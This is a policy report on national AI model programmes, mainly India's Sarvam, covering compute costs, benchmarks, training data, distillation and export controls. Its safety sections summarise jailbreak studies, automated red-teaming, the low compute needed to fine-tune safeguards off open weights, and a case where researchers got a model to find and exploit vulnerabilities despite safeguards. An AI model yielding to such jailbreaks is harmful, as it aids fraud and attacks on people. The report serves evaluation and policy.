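Sarvam's model still leads on the company's own test, but its four-point lead over a newer rival is much smaller than one would expect from a 90% win rate. The scoring differs, because the judge here marked each answer separately. Sarvam's model leads by a wide margin on one translation test and trails Gemma slightly on the others. Both Gemma models do better on knowledge about India, where a national model ought to have an advantage.

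These results have weaknesses too. A Gemini model judged the open-ended tests, and it may be biased towards the style of Gemma, which is also made by Google. Native speakers checked a sample of the translated questions that had passed automatic checks and found 27% invalid. But every model got the same questions, so bad translations are more likely to obscure differences between the models than to create them. NVIDIA has invested $75 million in Sarvam, so it had no obvious reason to make the company look bad.

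Sarvam-105B still works better in English than in Indian languages. In *IndicDBBench* (2026), a test of turning questions into database queries, the model's accuracy was on average 7.0 points lower in five Indian languages than in English. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the drop was 6.5 points.

The frontier had moved much further by August 2026. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) reports a best score of 94.1 on GPQA Diamond, against Sarvam's 78.7, and 91.2 on BrowseComp, against 49.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7 and Sarvam-105B 11.2. Claude used tools, and Sarvam doesn't say whether its model did, so this comparison may exaggerate the gap.

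In November Sarvam released an upgrade, Sarvam-105B-1711. *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it matched Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in the company's own tests, at less than a fifth of the price. Flash-Lite models are Google's cheap, fast tier, well below its flagships. India's best model is useful and inexpensive, but still a long way from the frontier.

### Results from South Korea, Switzerland and BharatGen

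South Korea's strongest model at the first contest review was LG AI Research's K-EXAONE, which has 23 billion active parameters. LG pre-trained it on 11 trillion tokens, using about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, twice the compute used for Sarvam-105B. In January 2026 it scored 32 on the Intelligence Index, close to gpt-oss-120B and well above Sarvam's 18. LG reported 79.1 on GPQA Diamond but only 49.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark on which Sarvam's model is also weak. The extra compute probably doesn't explain the whole difference on the index, since LG had also been building language models for years and had its own chips and engineers before the contest began.

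Switzerland's Apertus shows that pre-training compute alone doesn't make a strong assistant. The 70-billion-parameter version used 8.5 times as much pre-training compute as Sarvam-105B. In its developers' tests, it roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in language understanding, but Meta had released that model 14 months earlier, at the same size and trained on about the same amount of data. The Swiss team used only data it considered legally and ethically safe, and the first release had no large reinforcement-learning stage to teach it step-by-step reasoning. Apertus is therefore better suited to researchers who want to see how a model works than to users who want the best answers.

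BharatGen received about four times as much money as Sarvam, but its Param2 model is much smaller, with roughly 17 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active. Agarwal and Jain found results for Param2 mainly on Indian-language tests, such as MMLU in Hindi. Other Indian developers report results on few of these tests, so the scores can't be used to compare Param2 with Sarvam's models, let alone with frontier models.

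Of the 12 developers that IndiaAI had selected by February 2026, Agarwal and Jain found broad test results only for Sarvam and limited ones for BharatGen and the video company Avataar. They recommend that the government require every publicly funded developer to report results on a fixed set of tests and have outsiders repeat some of them. This would cost very little compared with the compute. Both work for the agency that runs India's national identity system, which is a Sarvam customer, but their proposal would expose Sarvam's weak results along with those of other developers.

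### The case that compute is the limit

More compute makes models better in a fairly predictable way. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 models and fitted an equation to their errors:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

$L$ is the model's average error in predicting the next token, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. $E$ is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Doubling both $N$ and $D$ quadruples the compute and cuts the avoidable error by about a fifth. By this rule, a 670-fold increase in compute would cut it by about two-thirds. The error falls much less than compute grows, but the gain is still large, and even a small reduction in error can make the difference between a model failing and completing a task with fifty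 steps.

The scores of Sarvam's two models are what one would expect if extra compute matters most on hard tasks. In NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's tests, the larger model scored 72 on science questions and the smaller one 60, while their scores on an easier mathematics test differed by less than a point. Some of the gain in science may come from post-training, because the larger model was a newer version.

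The benefits of research compute also compound. A company with a strong model can use it to write training problems, check answers and filter data for the next one, and with every experiment its engineers learn something that a poorer rival may not learn until much later. If this is right, a country that starts with a small budget falls further behind each year, even when it spends the money well.

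### The case that something else is

The opposing argument begins with algorithmic progress, the better training methods and data that let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months since 2012, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the 8-month rate, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

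OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. Three years later Sarvam-105B scored 90.6 with 1/28 of that compute, which implies that the compute needed fell about threefold a year. The comparison is rough and somewhat favours Sarvam-105B, because the model reasons before answering and MMLU questions have spread across the web since 2023. Still, a national programme can now train a model with abilities that only the richest companies' models had three years ago.

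If the trend continued, a developer that repeated a training run the size of Sarvam-105B's would match Grok 4 in about six years. A developer that used all of Sarvam's award on a single run would need about three years.

But the leading developers benefit from better methods too. Efficiency gains that everyone shares leave the relative gap unchanged, so a country with a constant budget still falls behind developers whose budgets grow. Small developers may also gain less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the efficiency gain since 2012 came from changes that help more as models grow, so progress for small models was much slower than earlier estimates implied.

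Whether cheaper training is enough depends on what the model is for. A chatbot that helps farmers fill in a form needs a fixed level of ability, which becomes easier to reach as training costs fall. A tool that defends a bank against hackers has to keep up with whatever the hackers are using, so cheaper training alone may not be enough.

Google's smaller Gemma model is stronger evidence that the size of the training run doesn't fully explain Sarvam's lower scores. Gemma has about 4 billion active parameters, fewer than half of Sarvam's, yet it scored higher on most of the tests in NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's comparison. Google may have trained it on many more tokens, but Google also had better-tested methods and far stronger models to learn from. Those advantages come partly from compute used for earlier research, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of compute.

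### How Chinese developers came close with less

China is the usual example of success without much compute. In August 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3, from Moonshot, had the best BrowseComp score in Agarwal and Jain's comparison, and Qwen3.8-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, led one test of operating a computer. American models led most of the other tests.

DeepSeek made the argument popular. It trained its V3 model in December 2024 with about 2.8 million H800-hours, which it estimated cost $5.6 million. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so Sarvam's award would have been enough for six such runs. But DeepSeek's figure covers only the final run. Its parent company had already bought about 10,000 A100s by 2021, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 newer Nvidia chips, many of them slower versions made for China.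 That would give one experienced team more chips than India's whole pool.

The same is true of smaller Chinese companies. Z.ai and MiniMax each spent a small fraction of what OpenAI did on a year of research compute, but Z.ai spent eight times the value of Sarvam's award and MiniMax spent five times. Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air is a particularly good comparison because it has the same total number of parameters as Sarvam-105B. Z.ai released it eight months earlier, and Sarvam itself reports that it scores 12.6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. The Chinese examples therefore show that a developer can approach the frontier with a twentieth of an American budget, but not that it can do so with a budget as small as Sarvam's.

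Chinese developers also learned from stronger models. In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers, which takes much less compute than finding good answers by trial and error. When DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it measured the benefit by comparing two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 47.0% on a mathematics competition after long reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after training on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

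Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot of collecting over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek of collecting over 150,000. If the accusations are accurate, MiniMax collected 16 times as many examples as DeepSeek used in its own experiment, enough to make a real difference. The number attributed to DeepSeek is too small to explain its success. Epoch AI points out that companies behind the frontier also save money in ordinary ways, by reading published research or simply knowing that something is possible.

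Sarvam says it produced all the answers in its fine-tuning data itself, which may have reduced its model's performance. It could now legally use a cheaper method, distillation, because DeepSeek's licence for R1 lets anyone train on the model's outputs. An Indian developer therefore doesn't have to break an American company's terms of service to learn from a strong model. But distillation mainly helps a developer catch up, since a student model rarely goes far beyond its teacher without much more compute of its own.

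### Whether the money should go to data

Compute takes 44% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget and the national dataset platform about 2%. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, the physicist Nishant Sahdev (2026) argues that these priorities should be reversed, because a government should pay for what wouldn't happen otherwise. Chip companies will make compute cheaper whether or not India subsidises it, and a GPU bought today will be close to scrap in about eight years.

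Indian-language data is becoming scarcer. Machine-written text is filling the web, privacy rules make collection more expensive, and some languages are losing their last fluent speakers. Sahdev would keep the compute subsidies but spend any additional money on paying consenting people to be recorded and on digitising court records, theses and All India Radio's tapes.

Training text in Indian languages is scarce. One large public collection of web text has more than 14 trillion words of English, while its multilingual counterpart has about 11 billion words of Hindi. Private collections are larger, but developers rarely share them. BharatGen is publicly funded, but it has not published the 2.6 trillion tokens of Indian-language text it reports for Param2.

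Compute can also be used to produce training data. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat used Gemma and other models to translate English documents into all 22 official languages, and published about 2.8 trillion tokens. Adding this text to natural Indian-language text improved their test models' knowledge and reasoning. They measured that translation into the main twelve languages took 0.335 GPU-hours per million English tokens. The 1.4 trillion tokens they processed in those languages would therefore take about 480,000 GPU-hours, less than Sarvam-105B's pre-training took. At ₹139 an hour, this would cost roughly ₹7 crore, excluding checking and rewriting.

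*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* acknowledges that translation can't add facts that the English text never contained. A model won't learn a village's farming practices from translated American web pages. Quality also varies by language. An early automatic check found text in other scripts in 41% of Odia documents and 0.4% of Hindi ones, though some of that text belonged there.

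Sahdev is also too confident about prices. GPU rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, and a startup that needs to train a model this year can't wait for next year's chips. But his main recommendation is right, because India doesn't currently have to choose between compute and data. The Mission is spending far less than its budget, and many of its GPUs are idle. Moving 5% of the compute allocation to the dataset platform would give it another ₹228 crore, more than doubling its budget, without reducing anyone's GPU time. The government could also require developers with large awards to share some of the data they collect.

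Talent is harder to measure. Sarvam needed little of its award for pre-training, so it was probably short of something besides chips. Its recent choices suggest that this included experienced people. In July 2026 it announced an office in San Francisco and hired Devendra Singh Chaplot, formerly of the French developer Mistral, to advise it on frontier models.

### Sarvam's trillion-parameter plan

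Sarvam announced at the same time that it was training a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India. According to Kanchwala, in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*, co-founder Pratyush Kumar said the model would compete in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research, and expected it within six months. That would be by the end of January 2027.

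The headline number says little about cost, because Sarvam hasn't published how many parameters will be active. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, is a useful guide. It has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, four times what Sarvam-105B needed. The next table estimates how long several jobs would take on the 2,000 Blackwell chips Sarvam has and the 10,000 it wants, assuming B200s:

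| Job | H100-hours | On 2,000 chips | On 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training like Kimi K2's | 2.4 million | 22 days | 4 days |
| The same, with experiments | 10–24 million | 3–7 months | 3–6 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning on Beam's scale | 18 million | 5 months | 1 month |
| A run the size of Grok 4's | 400 million | 10 years | 2 years |

Sarvam can therefore afford to pre-train such a model. The compute, including experiments, would cost about ₹140–330 crore ($15–35 million) at the Mission's six-month price, and Sarvam raised about $309 million in its latest funding round. But with 2,000 chips, it couldn't complete both the experiments and a Beam-sized reinforcement-learning stage in six months, and reinforcement learning is the stage that should help most with coding.

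Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 65.8 on SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as Claude 4 Sonnet. If Sarvam can match what Moonshot did 18 months earlier, its new model would close most of the gap in the March 2026 results. It would still be smaller than the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot and Alibaba, as 凤凰网's *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026) notes. Hemant Mohapatra of Lightspeed, a venture-capital firm invested in Sarvam, told the outlet that India can't simply copy foreign products and has to build and serve models locally, at lower prices.

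Sarvam will find it harder to keep prices low with a trillion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, the model fills the memory of 25 H100s, compared with three for Sarvam-105B. Serving it will take up many of the chips that Sarvam needs to train its next model.

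## What limited compute does to the safety of national models

Sarvam wants its trillion-parameter model to be good at coding and cybersecurity, skills that criminals can also use. The safety of such a model depends on how much harm it could do, how well its developer has limited that harm, and how carefully anyone has tested it. Limited compute mainly reduces the harm a model could do. It hardly justifies weak safeguards or missing tests, which mostly need people and data rather than GPUs.

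### How much harm a weaker model can do

A weak model is less useful to attackers, just as it is to everyone else. Sarvam-105B scored 1.5% on a hard test of coding in a terminal, so it would be little help in a long hacking operation. Its release also helped attackers little because they could already download stronger Chinese models for free.

That argument is weaker for Indian languages, which are Sarvam's speciality. A fraudster who wants convincing messages in Odia needs fluent text more than advanced reasoning. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of tests for Indian uses of AI, describes local risks such as forged documents for Aadhaar (the national identity system) and fake fraud alerts from UPI, a payment system that handles over 23 billion transactions a month. Nobody seems to have measured whether national models have made such fraud easier.

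Weak models also do harm through their mistakes. A chatbot that isn't capable enough might tell a farmer to use the wrong dose of pesticide. Artificial Analysis found that Sarvam-105B often gave a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer. These errors matter more when a government uses a national model in public services. A smaller training budget can therefore reduce deliberate misuse but increase accidents.

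### Where national models fall under the EU's thresholds

The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a rough guide to a model's abilities. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, meaning it could cause harm on a large scale. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

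*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* explains that developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them and deal with copyright. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them against hostile users, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect them from theft.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold |
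|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-105B (pre-training) | 7.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 7% |
| K-EXAONE (pre-training) | 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 15% |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 380% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5,000% |

Sarvam-105B is well above the lower threshold and far below the higher one. It is open source, and the Act exempts open-source models below the higher threshold from most of the documentation duties. If Sarvam offers the model in the EU, it needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but it doesn't have to test the model against hostile users. The thresholds have no legal force in India.

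National models could reach the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold sooner than their pre-training suggests, because reinforcement learning also counts towards it. Reflection used about 18 million H100-hours on reinforcement learning for Beam. At the 5–20% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for such work, this comes to between 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Adding pre-training gives a total of 6.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so Beam may already exceed the threshold. Sarvam's next model could exceed it too if the company does as much reinforcement learning.

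Only some subsidies are large enough for a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which takes about 8 million H100-hours at 35% utilisation. Sarvam's award was more than twice that, while the largest British award would cover about a sixth of it.

Models below a fixed compute threshold also become more capable every year as training methods improve. For example, GPT-4 is above the higher threshold, but Sarvam-105B, which scored higher on MMLU, is far below it. Distillation from stronger models has a similar effect.

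Training compute doesn't show how people will use a model. A small model that advises millions of patients can do more damage than a large one used in a laboratory. But developers can calculate training compute before training starts, whereas tests of dangerous abilities need a finished or nearly finished model. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models need close attention first, but a model below it isn't necessarily safe.

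### How Sarvam trained its model to be safe

Sarvam AI briefly described its safety training when it released the model. It drew up an organised list of risks and an internal specification of how the model should behave, inspired by the "constitutions" that frontier developers have published. It then built a fine-tuning dataset covering both standard risks and risks specific to India.

To find harder cases, Sarvam used automated red-teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. It then paired those prompts with safe answers and trained the model on the pairs.

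This is a sensible and fairly standard method, but Sarvam's description doesn't give the number of examples, the languages they cover or how much the model improved. Sarvam's model card, published with the weights, lists 15 benchmarks, none of which tests safety. Outsiders therefore don't know how well the method worked.

Sarvam's reinforcement learning, which came after fine-tuning, is a possible safety weakness. It covered mathematics, coding, science, web search and tool use. Sarvam rewarded correct answers and working code, and also scored answers for format, structure, overall quality and how well they followed instructions. Sarvam doesn't mention a reward for refusing harmful requests, although its measure of overall quality may include one.

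Sarvam also left out a penalty that some developers use to keep a model close to its earlier version during reinforcement learning, because the penalty can conflict with earning higher rewards. This is a common choice, but it removes one protection against the model losing behaviour it learned in fine-tuning, including caution. Running the same safety test before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the model became less cautious.

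### What safety work costs

Most safety work on a model of this size takes very little compute. The next table gives rough estimates for Sarvam-105B, which has 10.3 billion active parameters. The estimates assume 20% utilisation for training and filtering, and 5% for generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently.

| Work | Assumed size | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Testing responses to harmful requests | 7,200 prompts, 10,000 tokens per answer | 8 |
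| Safety fine-tuning | 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens | 9 |
| Testing hacking skills | 500 tasks, 20 attempts each, 100,000 tokens per attempt | 120 |
| Reinforcement learning on refusals | 50,000 prompts, 16 attempts each, 5,000 tokens per attempt | 800 |
| Filtering dangerous text out of the pre-training data | 12 trillion tokens, classifier with 1 billion parameters | 34,000 |

The five jobs would take about 35,000 H100-hours in total, or 0.2% of Sarvam's award. A real project would repeat most of them, but running all five ten times would use only 2%. A researcher could do everything except the filtering with fewer than 1,000 GPU-hours, well below the 5,000 at which requests on India's portal need a committee's approval.

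Compute is a bigger obstacle for some safety research. For example, to find out whether removing certain chemistry papers from the training data makes a model less dangerous, a developer might have to pre-train the model again, which would take Sarvam another 600,000 to 1 million H100-hours. Leading developers can run such experiments much more easily than national ones.

Safety filters, which check messages to and from a model, need more computing power as the model gains users. A filter with 1 billion parameters adds about 10% to the arithmetic for each token that Sarvam-105B processes. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a filter for Indian languages and also reports tests on six languages missing from the filter's training data, including Dogri, Konkani and Sanskrit. The paper identifies the shortage of high-quality, labelled safety data in Indian languages as a major difficulty.

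Producing that data takes skilled people. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) relied on 18 native speakers and reviewers to prepare and check 500 prompts in each of 12 languages. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026), a study of social bias, used a panel of 20 schoolteachers, academics and native speakers to review stereotypes about 27 groups. The panel removed some that were out of date or confused caste with ethnicity. An engineer working from an American list would probably have missed these errors.

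South Korean researchers did similar work for *AssurAI* (2025), adapting a list of AI risks to their own society. More GPU-hours don't give a country this kind of local knowledge, and a model developer in San Francisco is unlikely to have much of it. Omprakash Subbarao told Singh that India is also short of researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

### What tests of national models have found

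The clearest comparison of national and foreign models is *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) at Seoul National University. They tested how well models resisted jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards. They combined 10 harmful requests with 75 jailbreaks to get 750 answers from each model.

Meta's Llama 3 8B gave a harmful answer 15.6% of the time. Models from smaller companies that mainly serve their home market did so between 32% and 74% of the time. Two of these, a Thai model and a Nordic one, were made by further training Llama 3 8B, and they gave harmful answers two to three times as often as the original.

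Those two models are strong evidence that compute isn't the main problem. Their developers started with Meta models and weakened the safeguards, probably by accident, while teaching the models a new language. A subsidised startup that fine-tunes a foreign model runs the same risk, and should repeat the safety tests afterwards. But the study used only ten underlying requests and one collection of jailbreaks, and it tested models from 2024, none of them Indian.

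Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) tested an Indian model, Sarvam-M, in *IndicSafeEval*. Sarvam built this earlier 24-billion-parameter model on an open-weight model from the French developer Mistral. The researchers sent it and four other models 7,200 persuasively worded harmful requests in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. The table gives average results in per cent and leaves out answers that gave only hints or partial help.

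| Model | Harmful answer | Clear refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74 | 14 |
| Sarvam-M 24B | 70 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 10 |
| Llama-3-Nanda 10B (specialised in Hindi) | 39 | 39 |

Sarvam-M did about as badly as most of the others, even though it has at least twice as many parameters as any of them. Nanda's low average is misleading because the model gave harmful answers to 68% of the Hindi requests but only 23% of the Punjabi ones. Mondal and colleagues warn that a low rate can mean a model is bad at a language rather than safe in it. If so, improving a model's Punjabi could also make it more dangerous, unless the developer improves its safeguards at the same time.

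The AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers. In a check of 400 answers, people rated 67% as harmful and Gemini rated 73% as harmful, so the rates in the table may be several points too high. Larger or better-protected models did better but still failed often. On requests involving physical harm, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers about 46% of the time, compared with an average of 72% for the five models in the table.

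The failure rate also depends heavily on the test. Chae and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B failed 15.6% of the time, while Mondal and colleagues found that its close relative Llama 3.1 8B failed 69% of the time. Models can therefore be compared safely only within one study.

*Inspect India Evals* reports a much better result for Sarvam-M. The model refused every direct harmful request, resisted 80% of jailbreaks, and correctly handled every question about Aadhaar, UPI and other public digital services. But the evaluation used only five samples per task. A model that gives harmful answers 45% of the time would still pass a five-sample test about one time in 20.

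Sarvam-M got 60% on the bias test, and Google's Gemma 2 27B got 100%. Each model answered only five questions, so the difference is two answers and could easily be chance. The summary and the tables also give different overall scores for the models. The design is better than these first results because it penalises a model for refusing legitimate questions, such as how to enrol in Aadhaar. A model that refuses everything would look very safe on most jailbreak tests but be useless to the people a public service is meant to help.

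A third result for a Sarvam model is very weak evidence about safety. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages and reported a 96% jailbreak success rate for Sarvam 1, a base model with no training as an assistant. The headline rate also comes from harmless tasks with jailbreak wording around them, so it mostly measures whether a model follows instructions.

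None of these studies tested Sarvam-105B, BharatGen's Param2 or Apertus, so they don't show how safe the main publicly supported models are.

### Whether global models are safer in Indian languages

A national model's safety failures matter more if users could have used a safer foreign model. *IndicSafe* tested ten global models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Grok and Llama, on 6,000 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics. About a quarter of the prompts were harmless controls. GPT-4o rated 50.5% of the 60,000 answers safe and 18.7% unsafe. Another 18.4% were refusals, and the rest were ambiguous.

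Safety varied widely among the models included in the average. Almost half of the answers from Qwen1.5-7B, a small, old model, were unsafe, while Grok-3 gave safe answers 84% of the time. Claude Sonnet refused 27% of the prompts, which is good if those prompts were harmful but unhelpful otherwise.

The models were also inconsistent across languages. When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri asked a model the same thing in 12 languages, all 12 answers got the same safety rating only 12.8% of the time. In one example, answers about whether Brahmins are superior to other castes were rated unsafe in Hindi but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi.

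The 12.8% figure overstates how erratic the models are. If a model had an 84% chance of getting its usual rating in each language, independently of the others, all 12 ratings would match only about 12% of the time. Some of the inconsistency may also come from the judge, whose agreement with human reviewers was good but far from perfect.

A few developers of home-grown models publish their own safety results. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes Evon, an Indian model whose tests also use *IndicSafe*'s categories. Evon got 86.5% of 5,965 examples right overall and 85.6% of those involving harmful instructions, so it mishandled about one in seven of these. On a bias test, its results rose for one type of question and fell for the other. The developer warns that the scores don't guarantee the model is safe to deploy.

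In South Korea, the telecoms company KT attacked its own model with more than 30 techniques and compared it with rivals, according to *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026). KT reported strong results, but it designed the test itself, so an outside evaluator should repeat it. Still, KT and Evon's developer have given users more information for judging their models than a description of how they were trained.

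### Whether subsidies require safety tests

In its published call for foundation models, India asks applicants about fairness, bias and compliance with Indian law, but doesn't name a safety test that a model must pass before release. Singh's account of how the compute portal allocates GPU time doesn't mention a safety test either. An individual contract could include a safety milestone, but the milestones aren't public.

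The published criteria of Britain's Sovereign AI Unit don't include a safety test. Britain does have an experienced public evaluator, the AI Security Institute, which it set up in 2023 with a promise of priority access to the public supercomputers. It isn't clear whether the institute tests models that startups train on those machines.

South Korea was especially well placed to test for safety, because its government already compares every model in the national contest. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, reports that the August 2026 review divided its points between benchmarks, experts and users exactly as the first one had. The breakdown has no separate points for safety, although the experts may have considered it. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, and each will get GPU time worth about ₩40 billion ($29 million) over six months.

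The EU relies on general law, so a developer's duties under the AI Act don't depend on who paid for the chips. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the Commission gained its powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. But only developers of systemic-risk models have to test them against hostile users. The 2 million GPU-hours that Tilde won in the EU's 2024 competition were enough for about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold.

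In all four places, a developer can receive a large public award without any published requirement to pass an independent safety test. Developers usually test their own models, and academics sometimes test them after release.

A testing requirement could delay a release, and developers might train their models to pass a known test without making them much safer. Governments could reduce that problem by keeping some prompts secret. They could also count unnecessary refusals as failures, as *Inspect India Evals* does. India already pays developers in stages, so it could make a safety report one of the milestones without creating a new system.

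### India's AI Safety Institute

India announced its own safety institute in January 2025. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the IndiaAI Mission runs it through a hub, and universities, research institutes and companies take on projects under the Mission's programme for safe and trusted AI. This spreads the work among people who know different languages and fields, but with so many partners, it can be unclear who is responsible for testing a particular model before release.

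Safety tests of named models published by the institute are hard to find. *Inspect India Evals* names the IT ministry as its author, but the code is on a personal GitHub account and the paper doesn't present the tests as a condition of any award. The paper is better evidence that tools for official testing exist than that official testing takes place.

AI4Bharat, at IIT Madras, is building safety and capability tests based on what Indian users ask for, such as help with licences and government schemes. In July 2026 a team member told the institute's magazine that the tests would be out soon (Shaastra's *marking benchmarks*).

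The Mission could also make it easier for safety researchers to get chips. Subbarao suggested to Singh that researchers working on safety and on multilingual language processing should get a basic allocation first, with very little paperwork. Most of the portal's GPUs are idle, so this would take almost nothing from other users. Paying researchers and native speakers would cost more.

### Open weights

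Anyone can download Sarvam-105B, modify it and remove its safeguards, and its Apache licence allows commercial use. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes about as little compute as training it to refuse them, so the estimate of nine H100-hours for safety fine-tuning also applies to removing safeguards. At portal prices, nine H100-hours cost well under ₹2,000, although the job would need several GPUs at once to hold the model.

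Safeguards on an open-weight model protect ordinary users much better than they stop a determined attacker. They still matter because most people will use Sarvam's own service or an unmodified copy. But the developer can't recall the weights after release, so it should test for dangerous abilities beforehand.

For Sarvam-105B, this risk is probably small, since its skills are limited and stronger open-weight models already exist. The risk could be greater for the trillion-parameter model if it becomes as good at cybersecurity as Sarvam hopes. Sarvam could keep those weights private for a few months while outsiders test the model, though this would delay everyone who wants to build on it.

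Publishing the weights also makes a model easier to check. Mondal and colleagues could test Sarvam-M without asking the company for access, and researchers could do the same with Sarvam-105B. Outsiders have fewer ways to examine a private model trained with public compute, such as the one Cosine is building in Britain. Governments that don't require open weights could at least require developers to give access to a public evaluator.

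### More developers and more people checking

National programmes let more developers train capable models. Some of these developers are small, have few safety specialists and face strong pressure to release a model, especially under deadlines like those of South Korea's contest. BISI describes the same conflict between speed and thorough testing among AI companies generally.

The claim that limited compute makes AI less safe has little data behind it. Sarvam and most other national developers don't say how many people work on safety or how long they test a model before release, and nobody publishes a count of harmful incidents by developer. Chae and colleagues' results support the claim, but Sarvam-M's rate in Mondal and colleagues' study was close to those of several foreign models.

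Supporters can reply that national programmes also fund work that global companies neglect, including safety research in local languages and public institutes to test models. The failures of global models in *IndicSafe* show that this work is needed, but it is less clear that compute subsidies are supporting it. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri work for the American company Oracle, and Mondal and colleagues acknowledge funding from a British research council and IIT Jodhpur.

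National programmes could also help by training engineers and officials who understand large models well enough to regulate them. That is plausible, particularly in countries that would otherwise only buy finished products from abroad, but nobody has measured the effect.

India could settle some of these arguments cheaply. If IndiaAI ran a 7,200-prompt test on the models from all 20 projects it supports, and each model were as large as Sarvam-105B, generating the answers would take about 160 H100-hours. That would cost around ₹25,000 at the full portal price, plus the time of the people who write and check the prompts.

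## Alternatives to training a frontier model at home

Governments that can't afford to train a frontier model can rent one, usually from an American company. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two of the best American models without notice, and most users worldwide lost both for nearly three weeks. This risk is an argument for training models at home, but governments have cheaper ways to protect themselves against it.

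### How the US cut off two models

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards. It provided Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

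| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign person can use either model; Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| 26 June | The department exempts some trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign staff, from the rule on Mythos |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable worldwide |

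The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says it then tested several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and that they could do the same. If so, the order did little to keep these capabilities from attackers, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

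The order covered foreign nationals inside the US, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for Americans too. Buying access through another company gave no protection, because Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

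Customers had little reason to expect this. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely isn't an export, but the June letter treated it as one. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

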